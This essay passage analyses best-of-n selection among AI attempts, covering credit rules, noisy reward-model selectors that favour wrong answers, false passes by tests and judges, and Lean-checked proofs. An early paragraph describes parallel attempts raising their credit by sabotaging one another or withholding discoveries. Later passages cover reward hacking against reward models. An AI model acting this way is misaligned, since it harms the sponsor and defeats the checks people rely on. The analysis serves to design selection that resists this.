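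For right-or-wrong tasks, a fixed prize is much less harmful. The log-of-success method uses one, before a correction that reduces noise. It gives each group that contains a correct answer the same total credit and divides it equally among the correct answers. This works because an attempt can win only by being right, which is also what the sponsor wants. With graded scores, however, an attempt can improve its chance of finishing first while making the group's expected best result worse.

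Marginal-contribution credit also requires that attempts cannot affect one another. Suppose one attempt scores 100 and the best of the rest would score 60. Its marginal contribution is 40. If it could sabotage the others so that they all scored 0, its marginal contribution would rise to 100, although the sponsor would still receive 100. Refusing to share a useful discovery could raise its credit in the same way. Copies that work in isolation can neither sabotage the others nor withhold discoveries they would otherwise have shared. For agents that share files or exchange messages, crediting the whole group with its best result is noisier but removes the reward for sabotage.

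## When the selector mistakes luck for quality

So far we have assumed that the selector always recognises the best attempt. In practice it can use only a score, such as a reward model's rating, a referee's opinion or the number of tests passed, and an attempt may come first because of an error in its score. Scoring errors make every extra attempt worth less and can turn long shots from a good investment into a bad one.

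### A score with errors in it

Suppose the attempts' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation sᵥ. Each attempt's score is its true value plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation sₑ, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(sᵥ² + sₑ²). If mₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the winning score averages mₙ√(sᵥ² + sₑ²).

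On average, only a fraction sᵥ²/(sᵥ² + sₑ²) of any score is true value, because that is the share of the variance that true value accounts for. The rest is luck. Multiplying the winning score by this fraction gives the winner's expected true value:

mₙ sᵥ² / √(sᵥ² + sₑ²).

The table sets sᵥ to 1.

| Standard deviation of the error | Best of 2 | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 1.42 | 2.34 |
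| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.27 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.01 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.05 |

When the selector's error is 2, the winner of eight attempts has an average score of 3.18 but an average true value of only 0.64. The errors average zero over all the attempts but are positive on average among the winners, because a lucky error makes an attempt more likely to win. Picking from 64 attempts with this selector gives about the same average true value as picking from four with a perfect selector.

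Better scoring may therefore be a better use of resources than more attempts. With eight attempts, averaging four independent ratings of each halves the standard deviation of the scoring error from 2 to 1, which raises the expected quality of the selected attempt from 0.64 to 1.01.

Increasing the spread in true quality (sᵥ) helps more when the selector makes errors, because large differences are easier to see. Doubling sᵥ doubles the winner's expected value with a perfect selector, but more than triples it, from 0.64 to 2.01, when the selector's error is 2.

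### When some scores are less reliable than others

In this model, another attempt always helps at least a little, but it may not help when some scores are less reliable than others.

Suppose seven attempts have scoring errors of 0.5 and an eighth has an error of 2, perhaps because its answer is long and hard to check. Its true value comes from the same distribution as the others', but its scores are twice as spread out, so it wins 26% of the time, about double an equal share of 12.5%. When it wins, its true value averages 0.53, compared with 1.28 when one of the others wins.

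The sponsor would be better off without the eighth attempt. The best of the seven reliable attempts is worth 1.21 on average, and adding the eighth lowers the average value of the chosen attempt to 1.09, even before costs. The eighth is as good as the others on average, and it lowers the value only because its score is less reliable.

A selector that knew which score was unreliable could avoid the loss by shrinking each score towards the average, shrinking it more when its error is larger. It would count 80% of a reliable score but only 20% of the unreliable one. If the selector doesn't know which scores are unreliable, a higher score can mean a lower expected true value. Suppose half of all attempts have errors of 0.5 and the other half have errors of 2. An attempt that scores 2.2 then has an expected true value of 0.86, while one that scores 3.4 has 0.80, because a score that high very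 probably comes from the unreliable half.

Researchers who study organisations have found similar patterns in human careers. *A normative theory of luck* describes a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which early success breeds further success more strongly in some settings than in others. The most successful people tend to come from the settings where this effect is strongest, but early luck can overwhelm merit there, so exceptional success can be a sign of lower merit. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, shows that the average skill of those who survive selection can rise at first and then fall. This result doesn't depend on a link between skill and risk-taking and assumes only that performance equals skill plus noise.

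### Contests that pick the wrong entrant

Sponsors sometimes care more about who wins than about the winning result. For example, a firm promotes the winner of a contest to a harder job, and a user may try several models on one task to decide which to use for the next hundred. When entrants gamble, the ranking becomes a worse guide to their ability.

*Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000) studies a contest between entrants of high and low ability who choose only how much risk to take. Each knows its own ability but not the others'. A high-ability entrant that plays safe gets a good result, and a low-ability one gets a mediocre result. Either can instead gamble on an excellent result, but gets the worst possible result if the gamble fails. In the main example, half of all potential entrants have high ability, and the gamble succeeds 25% of the time for high-ability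 entrants and 20% for low-ability ones.

With two entrants, a low-ability entrant that plays safe can win only if its rival also has low ability, and then half the time, so its chance of winning is 25%. Gambling would give it a 20% chance, so it plays safe. Every other entrant also plays safe, so a high-ability entrant wins whenever there is one, which is 75% of the time.

A third entrant makes it more likely that someone in the contest has high ability. If everyone still played safe, a high-ability entrant would win 87.5% of the time. But a low-ability entrant that plays safe now wins only one time in 12, so it gambles, and the chance that a high-ability entrant wins falls to 66.5%. (Hvide and Kristiansen give 48.5% because their formula counts only two of the three possible arrangements of entrants, but the correct figure still supports their point.) With an unlimited number of entrants,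 everyone gambles and a high-ability entrant wins 56% of the time.

A better pool of entrants can also make a high-ability winner less likely. If the share of high-ability candidates rises from 50% to 60% in the two-entrant contest, low-ability entrants start to gamble, and the chance that a high-ability entrant wins falls from 75% to 74.4%. The drop is tiny and depends on the odds chosen for the example, so it shows only that a better pool need not help. In another version, Hvide and Kristiansen let entrants raise the variance of their results without limit, and the contest became a lottery because weak entrants did so.

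*Less competition, more meritocracy?* (Fang and Noe, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion about contests for grades, promotions and jobs. Lax standards or a restricted pool of candidates can make selection depend more on ability, because contestants gamble less.

These results depend on entrants wanting to win, and copies of a model may not. Even if they don't, a noisy selector can favour the copies whose scores happen to be unreliable.

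### When more attempts make the answer worse

Reward models seem to produce the harmful kind of error. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

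The highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). For small n, the means matter most, so correct answers tend to win. As n grows, the standard deviations take over. If correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong ones have a lower mean μ_w but a larger standard deviation σ_w, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

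n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

The turning point, n*, is about 7 if the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, but about 3,000 if the standard deviations differ by only 0.25. So no single number of attempts is safe for every task, and a small change in the reward model can change n* greatly.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured the decline directly in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They generated up to 512 responses per question with a 3-billion-parameter model and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The table gives the share of chosen responses that were correct.

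| Benchmark | At the best n | At n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On the last benchmark, choosing among 512 answers eliminated nearly all of the model's accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this drop to unusual responses, on which the reward model had little training. In one case, it gave a long, wordy, incorrect answer one of the highest scores among 1,000 responses. Max@k training on the same scores would make such answers more common.

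They correct for this by subtracting a penalty for unfamiliarity. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and its prediction error on a new response measures how unusual that response is. With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 attempts. This makes selection safer but could work against a long shot, since a correct answer reached by an unusual route may also look unfamiliar.

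A sponsor can also look for the best n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions on the scores, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses direction only once. A sponsor with some labelled examples can therefore find the peak by trying a few values. Yano and colleagues estimate the best n without labels, by fitting two normal curves to the scores and assuming the higher curve represents correct answers. Their rule improved accuracy and saved samples on problems where extra attempts did harm, but it did not raise accuracy on the others.

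### How much of the gain the selector captures

Pass@k gives the success rate of a perfect selector, so it overstates what a sponsor will receive. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model compare attempts to fix the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. They computed each score by averaging all the ratings the model might give, weighted by their probabilities, which produces fewer ties than taking the most likely rating. With three attempts per bug, the average attempt succeeded 76.1% of the time, and at least one attempt succeeded on 84.4% of the bugs. The chosen attempt succeeded 78.2% of the time, so selection captured only about a quarter of the possible gain.

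The gap can be far wider with many more attempts. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a model solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. Among thousands of attempts, at least one was correct on 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only about 43%.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates the causes of the missing successes for a 7-billion-parameter coding model with up to 500 attempts at each LiveCodeBench task. No attempt was correct on 57% of the tasks, so even a perfect selector could have solved only 43%. The selector used tests written by a model. An ideal use of those tests would have chosen a correct attempt on 34.0% of tasks, but the actual rule did so on only 26.3%. About half of the gap between 43% and 26.3% therefore came from weak tests, and the rest from using them poorly.

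Selection may not be worthwhile when attempts differ little in quality. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) reported that a perfect selector could have added only 3.03 percentage points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and predicted that selection by a language model would do more harm than good.

### What false passes do to long shots

Many selectors simply pass or fail each attempt. Let s be the chance that an attempt passes and a the chance that it is correct and passes. If the selector picks at random among the attempts that pass, Iyengar shows that the chosen answer is correct with probability

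(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ].

The first factor is the share of passes that are correct, and the second is the chance that at least one attempt passes. The second approaches 1 as n grows, but more attempts do not change the first, which therefore sets a ceiling on success.

Long shots are especially exposed, because they provide so many failures that could pass by mistake. In the running example, suppose the selector recognises every successful long shot but also mistakes a failed one for a success with probability f. A false pass replaces the safe 60 with 0. The first long shot therefore adds

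0.1 × 40 − 0.9f × 60 = 4 − 54f

to the expected result, and it still costs 2.

| Chance that a failure passes | Best number of long shots | Average after cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 64.9 |
| 1% | 5 | 61.9 |
| 2% | 4 | 59.8 |
| 3% | 2 | 58.5 |
| 4% | 0 | 58.0 |

A selector that correctly rejects 96% of failures is still too unreliable to justify even one long shot. At a false-pass rate of 10%, seven long shots and a safe attempt would produce 54.3 before costs, less than the safe attempt alone. Rejecting successes does much less damage than passing failures. If the selector never passed a failure but rejected half of the successes, the first long shot would add 2, the same as with a false-pass rate of 3.7%. A sponsor who wants to fund long shots should therefore prefer a strict selector to a lenient one.

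Real tests are often more lenient than this. Iyengar ran wrong programs for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, through its original tests. The tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder for fixed tests to catch, so a sponsor who changes models has to measure the tests' errors again.

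Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judgment with a majority vote of nine changed the success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes differed more, the same change added 4.8 points with 64 attempts.

False passes are also more common on hard tasks. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic check passed one. Human experts judged 28% of the sampled passing solutions wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. One of the language models that judged the same solutions flagged only 12.6% of the last group as wrong.

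Earlier failures are evidence that a task is hard. Suppose a model's attempts succeed 50% of the time on half of all tasks and 1% of the time on the other half, and 2% of wrong answers pass. If the first attempt passes, it has a 94% chance of being correct. If the first nine fail and the tenth passes, the task is almost certainly a hard one, and the tenth answer has only a 36% chance of being correct. Someone who sees only the passing answer can't tell which case applies.

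### Proofs that people read and proofs that Lean checks

In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that their contributors had solved without publishing the solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), some of the proofs it released were the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought its proofs for at least five of the ten problems were likely to be correct. It had at first believed its proof for problem 2 was also likely to be correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis.

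This mistake shows that a selector with every reason to be careful can still accept a wrong proof, though one case is little evidence of how often people misjudge proofs. Checking by hand also takes a lot of work. In First Proof's second round, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees for each.

Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, removes most of this error. A small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, published by the research group Epoch AI. All 68 were open in August 2026, and a model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

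The checker guards against cheating as well as mistakes. It compiles a submission in isolation, confirms that the theorem and every definition it depends on match the trusted version, rejects extra assumptions, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel. Users still have to trust the kernel, the checker, its isolation from the submission, and the original translation of the conjecture into Lean. Bloom reviewed the 18 translations that a program had produced for the benchmark.

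Each of five models had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, or about 3%, and the other four resolved none. If human referees had judged Astra's attempts and wrongly passed 3% of the failures, they would have accepted about two false proofs along with the two real ones. With Lean checking the proofs, a sponsor can run hundreds of such attempts and ignore the failures.

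Lean has the opposite weakness. It rejects a correct argument that the model cannot fully formalise, and the model may have to rebuild standard results that are not yet in Lean's library. This lowers the success rate and raises the cost of each success, but the running example suggests that long shots can still be worth attempting despite many false rejections.

Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a resolution at roughly $10,000, which they consider modest for an important open problem. They then ran GPT-6 Astra again, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it resolved five conjectures for over $220,000 in total, or more than $44,000 each. It resolved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts at 56 others resolved none of them. Even with a perfect selector, which removes false passes, attempts at the same conjecture tend to fail together.

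We know these odds because Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the list of problems in advance and reported the failures. Most announcements of AI proofs give only the successes, which Adamczewski and Bloom call "a numerator without a denominator". In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions, with versions in Lean, to ten problems whose main results had seen no progress for at least a decade, and said each had cost less than $2,000. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

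Lean makes the ten proofs trustworthy however many problems OpenAI tried, but the cost of each success depends on that number. If OpenAI tried only those ten, each solution cost at most $2,000. If it tried 500 at the same price per problem, each solution cost up to $100,000 and the chance of success was 2%. A sponsor deciding whether to fund a similar attempt would need to know roughly how many problems were tried.
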